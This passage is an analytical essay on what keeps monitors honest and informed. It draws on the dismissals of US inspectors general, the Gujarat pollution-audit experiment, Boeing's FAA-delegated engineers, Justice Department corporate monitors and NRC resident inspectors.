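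Reyes did not formally decide the merits. The government also argued that the notice rule was unconstitutional, and she put the case on hold, including the question of back pay, until the Supreme Court had decided a related dispute.

Her reasoning shows why a notice rule that protects the overseer's right to know is difficult to enforce when the monitor has to bring the lawsuit. The 30 days' notice exists mainly for the benefit of Congress, which lost its chance to question the President before the inspectors general left. But the inspectors general brought the case, and they had lost only one month of assured work.

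A statute allowed the President to remove commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down this protection by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling a 1935 precedent. The majority reasoned that officers who exercise the President's power must answer to him, and that they do so only if he can remove them at will.

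The majority did not need to address inspectors general. Their statute does not require particular grounds for dismissal, so its strongest protection is much weaker than the one the Court struck down. The President's lawyers can still argue that a compulsory 30-day wait forces him to keep someone he no longer trusts, and the majority wrote that Congress may not "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work". Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, had already sided with the government in the eight plaintiffs' case. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025), he argued that removal at will is the overwhelming default under the Constitution and that none of the narrow exceptions applies.

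A duty to explain a dismissal, however, leaves the President's choice intact. Inspectors general also spend much of their time examining the government's own conduct, whereas the majority's examples of executive power were making binding rules, judging cases and suing private parties. But inspectors general also issue subpoenas and investigate contractors for fraud, so the distinction is not clean. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court also left open how far Congress may protect "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official, from removal. Inspectors general work under their agency heads and may well belong in that group.

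In July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare requests for judgment without a trial and to schedule a conference for late August. If the inspectors general win, the most they can realistically expect is money.

### The budget office and the inspectors' council

By this point in the dispute over dismissal, the administration had also begun to use its power over budgets. In 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) refused to release money that Congress had appropriated for the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency. Congress created the council in 2008 to train inspectors general's staff, run shared services and investigate complaints against inspectors general. The council told Congress that its legal functions would cease and that it would furlough 25 employees on 1 October, as Bogardus (2025) reported in *Trump faces GOP pushback over axing watchdog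 group*. Two senior Republican senators, Susan Collins and Chuck Grassley, asked OMB to reverse the decision.

The inspectors general who still had their jobs stood to lose services they needed to do their work. Mike Ware, one of the eight plaintiffs, told CBS News that nearly 30 of their offices relied on the council to host their websites, where the public reads their reports. Mark Greenblatt, a former chair of the council, alleged that the budget office was retaliating for the council's review of a Trump-appointed inspector general. An official at the budget office had given a different reason, calling the council corrupt.

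The Government Accountability Office, the audit body that works for Congress, found that the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) often missed legal requirements when it investigated inspectors general, according to Newhouse's *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (2026). The finding lent support to a bill to abolish the council, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General Oversight Act of 2025* (2026). A House committee voted in September 2026 to advance the bill, which would give the White House authority over inspectors general, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026).

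The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, had called for reform of the council's investigations in *From Sleeping Dogs to Watchdogs*, but it opposes the bill because OMB would take over. POGO's *Don't Put Independent Watchdog Office Under White House Control* gives the hypothetical example of an inspector general investigating whether OMB has unlawfully withheld money. Under the bill, OMB could set that inspector general's priorities, settle disputes about jurisdiction and shape the office's workforce.

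Budgets can also give the monitored agency power over its monitor. In October 2026 eleven Democratic senators told the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, not to go ahead with "unlawfully slashing" its inspector general's budget, according to *Dems Want FHFA To Restore Internal Watchdog's Funding* (Monterose, 2026). For the cabinet departments, the President proposes the cuts, and his 2027 budget would give their inspectors general 12% less on average, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs*. Also according to that report, more than 70% of inspector general posts needing Senate confirmation were vacant, up from 32% when the President took office. A 2008 provision lets an inspector general attach an objection to the President's figure, but a vacant post has no confirmed inspector general to write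 one.

### Does a secure job produce truthful reports?

The usual case for protecting monitors from dismissal goes like this:

1. The monitor knows something that the monitored system wants to hide.
2. She would report it truthfully if nobody could punish her for it.
3. A secure job means that nobody can punish her.
4. Her report reaches somebody who will act on it.

Fear of dismissal can keep inspectors general quiet. Suppose one would give up three months' pay to report honestly, and dismissal would cost her two years' pay. She will stay silent if she thinks reporting carries more than a one-in-eight chance of dismissal. Mass dismissals raise that estimate among the inspectors general who remain and those appointed later.

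But Atkinson had no job security and reported anyway. People differ greatly in how much risk they will take to tell the truth, so choosing the right person can replace some of the protection. Job security matters most for ordinary officials, who are honest when the risk to them is low.

Job security alone can leave an overseer no better informed, because a secure monitor may report more of what she finds but investigate less. In a hypothetical case, an insecure monitor investigates 60% of serious problems and reports 40% of those, so the overseer hears of 24% of serious problems. If a secure monitor reports 80% of what she finds but investigates only 30% of serious problems, the overseer still hears of 24%.

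Monitors can also focus on the wrong things. In 1993 the political scientist Paul Light argued in *Monitoring Government* that inspectors general had done much more to catch violations after the fact than to find out why programmes kept failing, because Congress and the White House rewarded recoveries and convictions that they could count. Inspectors general still report such totals, which for 2017 came to $54.6 billion in potential savings and recoveries, and 14,562 prosecutions, lawsuits and other sanctions. Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026), one of whom is New York State's inspector general, want them to give priority to improving government performance, protecting vulnerable people and promoting democratic integrity. Progress on these goals is harder to count, and tenure alone would not change what overseers reward.

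Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, is the most prominent example of an inspector general accused of staying silent. Brookings' *Who is watching the watchdogs?* describes allegations that he covered up the Secret Service's deletion of text messages connected with the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The inspectors' council investigated him, but it can only recommend action, and Presidents Biden and Trump both left him in his post. The Daily Herald's *Trump administration moves to defund inspector general watchdog group* describes the council's findings against him as a source of conservative anger at the council. Cuffari had no more legal protection than other inspectors general, but only a president could dismiss him, and an inspector general's silence seldom harms a president.

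Defenders of the 2025 dismissals think an unaccountable monitor is the greater danger. The *Washington Examiner*'s *The inspectors general have a circle of unaccountability* welcomed the dismissals as a first step towards restoring accountability. The complaint is partly fair, since the council that investigates inspectors general is made up of inspectors general. This defence would be stronger if the dismissal emails had accused anyone of idleness or bias. A president required to give detailed reasons could still remove an idle inspector general by describing the idleness.

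A hardworking monitor who has no fear of dismissal may still shade her reports because she agrees with the people she is watching, and protecting her from dismissal then keeps a biased monitor in office. Some of the replacement inspectors general have raised this worry. Trump's nominee for Veterans Affairs, Cheryl Mason, had been advising that department's secretary, and his nominee for the Labor Department, Anthony D'Esposito, was a former Republican congressman. *Trump Is Turning Government Watchdogs Into MAGA Lapdogs*, an opinion piece in *The Daily Beast*, accuses two of Trump's appointees of promoting the administration's initiatives. These are reasons for suspicion, not proof that any particular finding is false. *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs* (Lerner, 2026) describes inspectors general as caught between the administration's priorities and the independence that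 their statute gives them.

Even if nobody can dismiss an inspector general, officials can still punish one by cutting the office's staff and budget or taking down its website. They can then justify the cuts as saving money.

The argument is weakest where the overseer is the wrongdoer. An inspector general who reports a corrupt contractor to an honest secretary needs protection only from the contractor and perhaps from some of the secretary's staff. If the secretary is corrupt, the inspector general needs Congress to hear about it. If the President is involved, the inspector general depends on Congress being willing to act against him. In Atkinson's case, the House impeached the President and the Senate acquitted him. Having two overseers helps only if at least one of them wants to hear about the wrongdoing. Atkinson's legal position would have been the same whichever party held the House,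 but the committee chairman who issued the subpoena came from the party opposed to the President.

One alternative is to put the monitor outside the executive branch. The comptroller general, who heads the GAO, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, but a monitor who only investigates and reports does not need that power. In the past two years the GAO has repeatedly found that OMB's spending freezes were unlawful.

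The President still nominates the comptroller general. In November 2026 senators questioned his nominee, Eric Ueland, the deputy director of OMB. By statute a ten-member commission recommends at least three candidates after a long review, but that did not happen this time, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*. Ueland promised to be nonpartisan. More than 20 former inspectors general opposed him, and Senator James Lankford, a Republican who thought him a great candidate, was unsure whether the White House had followed the spirit of the law. If the Senate confirms Ueland, the long term that protects the GAO from presidents would also protect him from later presidents into the 2040s.

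## Who chooses and pays the monitor

An inspector general's salary does not depend on what the office reports, and a president who wants to replace an inspector general has to dismiss them publicly. Private monitors often have much less protection, because the organisation they check is also their customer and can let their contract lapse without having to explain why.

This conflict of interest can arise without any client asking for a favour or making a threat, because the auditor only has to notice which clients leave. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $10,000 a year from each client. Clients who get a clean report renew nine times out of ten, and clients who get a bad one renew half the time. A firm that writes only clean reports can expect to keep each client for nine more years. One bad report cuts this to five, so it costs the firm four years' profit, or $40,000.

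Fear of exposure, however, gives the firm a reason to be honest. If it has twenty clients and would lose them all when a false report came to light, it risks $1.8 million of future profit. A false report then costs it $90,000 on average if the chance of exposure is 5%, which makes honesty more profitable, but only $18,000 if the chance is 1%, which makes lying more profitable. A monitor that depends on the monitored system for its income can therefore still be honest if somebody is likely to check its work.

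### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays a private audit firm, which should visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and send its report to the plant and to the state's pollution control board. As safeguards, the court limited a firm to three years in a row at the same plant and allowed the board to strike off auditors who file false reports.

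Auditors and plants told researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Firms that charged less than the measurements cost were presumably not taking all of them. Officials at the board thought the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

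Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board on a two-year experiment. It covered all 473 plants that were eligible for private audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The old system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

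1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that firm.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made back-checks, which are second inspections of the same thing by someone else. They repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
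4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year the engineers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of plants within the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and 73% in the band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found 59% of plants above the limit and only 19% in that band. Auditors had apparently picked numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because writing down a routine pass cost less than measuring. Across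 all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings under the old system.

The reforms cut these false reports by about 80% and closed about 70% of the gap between the pollution levels auditors reported and those the back-checks found. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant under the reforms than at an ordinary client's plant, so the improvement did not come only from the reforms attracting more honest firms.

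Some false reporting continued at the reformed plants, where auditors reported 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, while back-checks found only 14% there.

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured the plants' emissions and found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the reformed system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

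Better reports reduced pollution where plant owners expected the board to act on them. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and few plants moved from breaking the limits to meeting them. The board threatened closure or ordered a plant's electricity cut off in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

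#### Which reform deserves the credit?

The experiment measured only the combined effect of the four reforms, because every reformed plant received all of them. The sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues have weaker evidence on two of the reforms. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, and there was no such jump at the other plants. Another change at that time could explain the jump, but nothing obvious changed. There is also some evidence on back-checks. Auditors who had recently had one at an ordinary client's plant reported more accurately at such plants afterwards, which suggests they had realised someone might be checking.

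There is no comparable evidence for random assignment or the central pool, which took the auditor's appointment and pay out of the plant's control. An overseer who introduced only those two would be relying on theory. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If a pool paid the fee but the plant chose the auditor, the plant could still shop for a lenient one. With back-checks alone, a reputation for leniency would still win clients. With higher pay alone, auditors would keep the extra money without auditing better. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

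The two-year experiment was also too short to show whether the back-checkers would eventually collude with the auditors. The researchers assigned the auditors themselves and raised the money for the pool, so a permanent scheme would need someone else to do both. They tentatively estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air.

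### Factory audits and unconscious bias

Many international brands send auditors to check their suppliers' factories against a code of conduct. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. They found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Auditors also reported fewer when members of the audit team had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

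Suppliers were not randomly assigned to pay for their own audits, so those that paid may have run better factories. That explanation is harder to apply to the other results, since an untrained audit team does not make a factory safer. Auditors evidently differ in how much they find, and a buyer that takes over payment but sends inexperienced auditors may still miss many problems.

Duflo and colleagues' auditors probably knew that their figures were false. The psychologists and economists Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore have argued since the 1990s that honest auditors also reach wrong conclusions, because people who want a particular conclusion find the evidence for it more convincing. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, objects to companies hiring, paying and sometimes firing the auditors who are supposed to protect their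 shareholders, but does not allege corruption.

In one of their experiments, 139 auditors from a large accounting firm read five ambiguous cases and judged whether the accounts met the usual standards. Half imagined that they had been hired by the company, and half by another firm doing business with it. Auditors in the first group were about 30% more likely to approve the accounts, even though the relationship was hypothetical and no money depended on it.

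In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore and his colleagues tested whether people in this position believe what they report. They compared participants' public statements with private judgements that were rewarded for accuracy. The private judgements leaned the same way as the public ones, so the participants were apparently not knowingly shading their reports to please a client.

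If so, penalties for lying will do little to deter biased auditors, because they think they are telling the truth. According to James Martin's summary of an article that the three published in 2002, making auditors disclose a conflict of interest could even increase their bias, and stricter accounting standards are unlikely to help, because very little ambiguity is enough to produce biased judgements. The three preferred to remove the conflict itself, for instance with fixed contracts during which a client cannot dismiss its auditor and after which it cannot rehire the same firm.

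These experiments show that a slight connection can affect judgement, but they don't measure the size of the effect in real audits, where colleagues review the work and a firm's reputation is at risk. The Gujarat results also show a limit of the theory. A reading of airborne particles leaves little room for interpretation, and auditors there became more accurate soon after someone checked their work, as people would if they had been inventing figures. Unconscious bias matters more when a finding depends on judgement, such as whether a company's customers will pay their debts or whether its managers take safety seriously. Back-checks are also weaker in those cases, because a second inspector who disagrees may hold a different but reasonable opinion.

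### Boeing's delegated engineers

An employee who monitors her own employer depends on that one company, whereas an audit firm that loses a client has others. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, relies on more than a thousand such employees. It lets approved manufacturers certify some of their own work under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. Members of Boeing's unit approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing employs and pays them.

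In October 2018 and March 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software that few pilots knew about repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software, with results he called catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA inside the company knew about the test, but none told the FAA. In a survey Boeing carried out in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

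The Department of Transportation inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* (2021) similarly found that Boeing's structure did not ensure that the unit's members were "adequately independent". The FAA accepted all 14 of the report's recommendations.

Managers can punish a member of the unit without dismissing anyone. In 2020 the FAA alleged that Boeing managers had harassed staff to make them inspect aircraft faster and had threatened to replace them. Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020) reported that the FAA also accused these managers of refusing to interview a well-qualified manager for a promotion because that manager had filed a report of undue pressure.

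Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new unit member a manufacturer selects. The Act also prohibited a manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with members' work, and manufacturers from stopping members talking to the FAA. The manufacturer still selects the members, sets their pay and decides their promotions.

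The Act also set up an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture and its delegated unit. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and read over 4,000 pages of company documents for its 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. Boeing had by then given the unit's engineers new supervisors, which the panel agreed left fewer opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. Some engineers hardly dealt with their new supervisors and kept reporting to the old ones. A company supervisor who influenced an engineer's pay and career also helped assess the engineer's work for the FAA each year.

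The panel also heard of cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both a member of the unit and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. A member who resists her employer achieves little if the overseer then sides with the employer. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

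The pressure continued while the panel was working. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of them, a Boeing employee from outside the unit pressed a member to sign off a 737 MAX to keep to the delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Ryan (2026), in *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*, reported that Boeing paid the fine without announcing it publicly. The fine is a small fraction of the price of one 737, so it does little to offset the pressure to deliver on time.

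The FAA has meanwhile returned powers it had taken from Boeing. It had stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates, the final confirmation that a finished aircraft is safe to fly, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. FAA officials tried to hand the power back in 2023. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power* reports that the inspector general found the officials had no objective criteria and had based the 787 decision on three inspections. The inspector general then urged the FAA to set measurable criteria before trying again. The FAA promised to do so by 30 September 2025, according to a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee. On 29 September it began letting Boeing issue certificates for some aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks.

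In July 2026 the FAA (2026) let Boeing resume issuing the certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, because the two had alternated weeks for eight months and the FAA's weeks and Boeing's had produced "comparable production quality findings". The comparison was reasonable, since both were inspecting similar aircraft from the same factories. But Boeing's staff knew that FAA inspectors would be back the following week, much as Gujarat's auditors knew about the back-checks. The comparison cannot show how strict Boeing's staff will be once the FAA stops taking turns, although the agency says it will continue to inspect and audit the production line.

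### Corporate monitors

A company and its overseer share the choice of a corporate monitor. When a company settles a criminal case with the US Justice Department, prosecutors may require it to accept an outside monitor, usually for a few years, to check whether it is fixing the faults that led to the crime. The company typically nominates three candidates and says which it prefers. Prosecutors interview them, and senior officials approve one or ask for more names. The company pays the monitor's fees.

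Department policy limits what a company can offer its monitor afterwards. Polite's (2023) *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* barred companies from hiring their former monitors for three years, up from two. He also applied the rules for monitors to everyone on a monitor's team, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Clarifies Monitorship Factors and Monitor Selection Considerations*. These rules delay the most obvious reward, being hired by the company, but a monitor's next appointment still depends on another company nominating them. Many monitors are partners in law firms that also defend companies against prosecutors, and a reputation for being difficult could lose them both monitorships and defense work.

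Under Polite's policy, prosecutors weighed ten factors, with no presumption for or against appointing a monitor. Galeotti's *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2025) replaced that policy on 12 May 2025. Galeotti, then head of the department's Criminal Division, thought that monitors often did more harm than good. The Anti-Corruption Report's *Assessing the Criminal Division's 2025 Take on Compliance Monitors* quotes his complaint that they can "stray from their core mission, and unduly interfere with business". Prosecutors should now appoint a monitor only when they cannot expect the company to prevent a repeat of the misconduct, or to build an effective compliance programme, without outside help. According to Mondaq's *Think Compliance Got Easier*, the department also began to review every existing monitorship to decide whether it was still needed.

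According to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025), the main changes to how monitors work are limits on costs and regular meetings between the company, the monitor and prosecutors. There is some reason to worry about cost, because a monitor who bills by the hour, and whom the company cannot dismiss, has an incentive to keep finding more to examine. If prosecutors approve the budget, they can control costs without letting the company decide how much its monitor can afford to investigate. The meetings let prosecutors settle disputes early, but they also give the company repeated chances to argue for a narrower inquiry.

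The decline in monitorships began before the new policy. The department's Fraud Section imposed five in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024, and one in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Building Trust From Day One*. Polite's policy was in force for most of 2023 and 2024, so its formally neutral rules did not lead the section's prosecutors to appoint monitors.

Boeing's criminal case ended without an independent monitor. In 2021, prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to defraud the FAA over the 737 MAX software, but agreed to drop the charge if it kept certain promises. In 2024 they decided that Boeing had broken them, and negotiated a guilty plea that included an independent monitor for three years. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea that December, partly because it left the court almost no role in choosing or supervising the monitor.

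In May 2025 the two sides reached a different settlement. Boeing agreed to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including compensation for the victims' families, and to hire a compliance consultant who would report to the government. In November O'Connor dismissed the charge at the prosecutors' request. He wrote that he did not think the agreement served the public interest but that he had no power to refuse.

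In mid-2026, Boeing was paying both the employees who certified its aircraft and the consultant who checked whether it was keeping its promises. FAA inspectors still watched the production line but no longer issued the certificates.

### Why let the company pay?

The strongest argument for the Boeing arrangement is expertise. View from the Wing puts the FAA's certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more, and argues that the agency could never reproduce what the company knows. But this is a reason to use Boeing's engineers, not to let Boeing set their pay. The FAA could pay them and recover the cost from Boeing. Many would still hope for a career at the company, so the change would reduce the conflict of interest without removing it.

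Making the company pay also saves public money, and it seems fair that a company that broke the law should pay for its own supervision. An overseer can achieve both by charging a compulsory fee. Nuclear plants pay most of the NRC's costs, including its inspections, but a plant cannot choose its resident inspector or pay less after a bad report. Low prices can be misleading. Audits in the Gujarat experiment cost almost twice as much as ordinary ones, but the ordinary price was often too low to cover the measurements.

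The last common argument is speed. A company can hire an auditor without waiting for a government budget, and delegated engineers can certify an aircraft as soon as it is ready. The FAA (2025) adds that when Boeing issues the certificates, government inspectors have more time to observe critical stages of assembly and can catch faults earlier. This is plausible, but the Boeing employee who pressed the member of the unit to sign also wanted speed, so an overseer that delegates for speed needs to watch closely for that pressure.

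Some economists expect reputation to keep company-paid monitors honest, because an auditor's reports are worthless if nobody trusts them. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices even in Gujarat, but the effect was clearly too weak to keep the reports truthful. They also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

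### Separating the choice from the payment

The arrangements differ most in what the monitored company can do after it receives a bad report.

| Monitor | Who chooses | Who pays | What the company can do after a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gujarat auditor | The plant | The plant | Hire a different firm next year |
| Auditor in the Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Nothing through the contract |
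| Member of Boeing's unit | Boeing, with FAA approval | Boeing | Withhold a rise or promotion, although this may be illegal |
| US corporate monitor | The company nominates, prosecutors approve | The company | Dispute the cost and scope with prosecutors |
| Resident nuclear inspector | The NRC | The NRC, largely from compulsory fees | Complain to the NRC |

Paying monitors from a pool of fees breaks the link between a particular report and a particular payment. If an industry association runs the pool, however, the companies may together regain the influence that each lost individually. If an overseer runs the pool or pays monitors from its own budget, the monitors depend on the overseer, as inspectors general do.

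Random assignment stops the monitored company from choosing its monitor. It also makes a secret side payment harder to arrange, because neither party knows in advance whom it will be dealing with. It works best when many monitors can do the same job. Duflo and colleagues could draw on dozens of certified audit firms, and more volunteered than the study needed. The researchers suggest longer assignments where a monitor needs months to learn a company's books. Where only a few organisations have the skills, as with testing advanced AI models, there may be hardly any monitors to choose from.

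Corporate monitors fall between these cases. Plenty of lawyers and accountants can do the work, and the Justice Department already vets them one case at a time. It could instead keep a list of approved monitors for each industry and draw one at random for each settlement. The company would still pay, within a budget that prosecutors approve, but monitors would no longer need companies' goodwill to get their next appointment.

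## What the monitor can see

A monitor can judge only the evidence she sees, even if those she monitors neither chose her nor pay her. Suppose an overseer hires a monitor who never lies, cannot lose her job and reports directly to him, but who sees only the files that a chemical plant's managers give her. They leave out anything that looks bad, so she truthfully reports that she found nothing wrong.

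A monitor who would write a clean report whatever the state of the works can do more harm than having no monitor. Say the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the works has a dangerous fault, and sends in his own engineers whenever he puts the chance above 10%. Without a monitor, he would send them. But he believes that she would notice nine faults out of ten, so he expects a clean report in 82 cases out of 100: the 80 in which nothing is wrong and two in which she has missed a fault. When her clean report arrives, he puts the chance of a fault at 2 in 82, or about 2.4%, and doesn't send his engineers. The chance is still 20%, because she would have written the same report either way.

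The harm depends on the overseer misunderstanding what the monitor sees. If he knew that the managers had picked her files, he would ignore her clean report, send the engineers and waste only her salary. Because she is honest, he has good reason to trust her, and he may wrongly trust her evidence too. The managers can also show her reports to lenders, journalists or a court, who know even less about how she got the files.

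A monitor can partly protect herself against missing records if she knows which records ought to exist. For example, if the law required a pump test every month, a nuclear inspector who received ten test records for a year would notice the gap.

### Who controls the evidence

Monitors get their evidence in six main ways. The table lists them by how much control they leave the monitored system, from most to least.

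| Kind of access | What the monitored system can still do |
|---|---|
| Answers to questions | Mislead, or stay silent about anything the monitor does not ask |
| Documents on request | Choose, delay or withhold the documents |
| Standing access to live records | Keep things out of the records in the first place |
| Unannounced physical presence | Hide what is out of sight or out of reach |
| Private talks with staff | Make staff afraid to talk |
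| Evidence the monitor produces herself | Behave differently if it knows when and where she will measure |

A manager can invent answers to a monitor's questions on the spot. Documents are usually harder to fake, but whoever fetches them decides which are relevant. With standing access, the monitor can browse and may find something she would not have known to request. China's live pollution feed was this kind of access, but officials got round it by stuffing cotton into the samplers.

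Private conversations shift some control over what the monitor learns from managers to ordinary employees, as long as no manager or company lawyer is in the room. The monitor depends least on anyone's cooperation when it produces the evidence itself. Olken's engineers could find out how much gravel was in a road without the village's receipts because they dug up the road. This kind of access is also the most expensive, and the monitor needs the skills to use it.

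The order is only rough, because ten minutes with a frank welder may reveal more than a month of walking round a plant. A monitor with several kinds of access can also check what she learns from one against another. If the log records a pump test at three in the morning, she can ask the night shift whether it took place. Evaluators inside AI companies work under agreements that combine these kinds of access in different proportions.

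### Resident inspectors

Resident nuclear inspectors have all six. The NRC's access rule, which was still in force in February 2026, lets them move around a plant like regular employees if they identify themselves and follow the plant's measures for security, radiation protection and personal safety. Neither employees nor contractors may announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector allows it, which keeps a control-room crew from tidying up before an unannounced visit.

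People have disagreed about how quickly a facility must admit an inspector under a rule requiring "immediate" access. The operator of one facility told the NRC that an inspector who arrived unannounced outside working hours might have to wait while it called in an escort, and argued that such a minor delay did not break the rule. Because several of the agency's regional offices were concerned about such questions, its lawyers issued guidance on what the rule's wording meant.

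Inspectors also see more once they know what is normal at a plant. The NRC limits how long they may stay at one site because they may grow too close to the staff, but each departure removes somebody who would notice an unfamiliar noise or a valve in an unusual position. In 1997 the NRC was already weighing objectivity against experience in setting the length of postings. Its resident inspectors were then less experienced on average than in the past, and more of them had left the programme in each of the previous four years.

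In September 2025 the NRC's commissioners raised the limit on how long a resident inspector can stay at one site from seven years to ten, because the agency was struggling to fill the posts. They also wanted to let inspectors who finish a posting work remotely for up to three years, so that they need not move house at once (Safford 2025, *Staff Requirements*). The old limit had forced inspectors to move at least every seven years, as Commissioner Hanson pointed out when he voted for the change (Hanson 2025, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*). NRC's *Benchmarking* compared its 119 resident inspectors, at 57 locations, with similar staff at other agencies. The Department of Energy sets no limit, and most of its on-site representatives stay at one facility for their whole careers. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites, dropped its limit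 in 2022. None of the agencies was worried about objectivity, but this is weak evidence that the limits were unnecessary, because an agency that never looks for a loss of objectivity is unlikely to find one.

Longer postings have not yet solved the shortage. In 2025, seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed, according to the NRC's review of its own performance, although this was better than in earlier years. The NRC's measure of inspectors' objectivity, which tracks how much experience they get elsewhere, also received the worst rating. The agency blamed that autumn's government shutdown and expected the rating to recover in 2026.

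### Fewer hours on site

On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved most of the inspection cuts that Nilsen had reported as proposals (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Routine inspection of a typical site with two reactors had taken 2,012 hours a year (King, 2026, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*). Together with changes made in 2025 and others planned for security, the decision cuts this by 38%, to about 1,250 hours. Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors, who will take over some of the work of visiting specialists from the regional offices. The agency has not decided whether to have resident inspectors for new types of reactor.

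Some of the remaining inspection also gives the monitored plant more control over the evidence. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), inspectors will work remotely when documents and staff interviews are sufficient. Documents and interviews are the kinds of access that a plant can influence most. By 2028 plants will also take over the drills in which mock attackers test their guards, and the NRC will observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

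The NRC's best argument for the cuts is that plants have become safer. King reports that the number of events that could have led to a damaged reactor core fell by about 60% over 25 years. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have averaged roughly half their rate in the first five years of the century, though they rose slightly towards the end of the period. The shutdown figures are good evidence because emergency shutdowns are obvious and leave little room for interpretation, but we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from the inspections.

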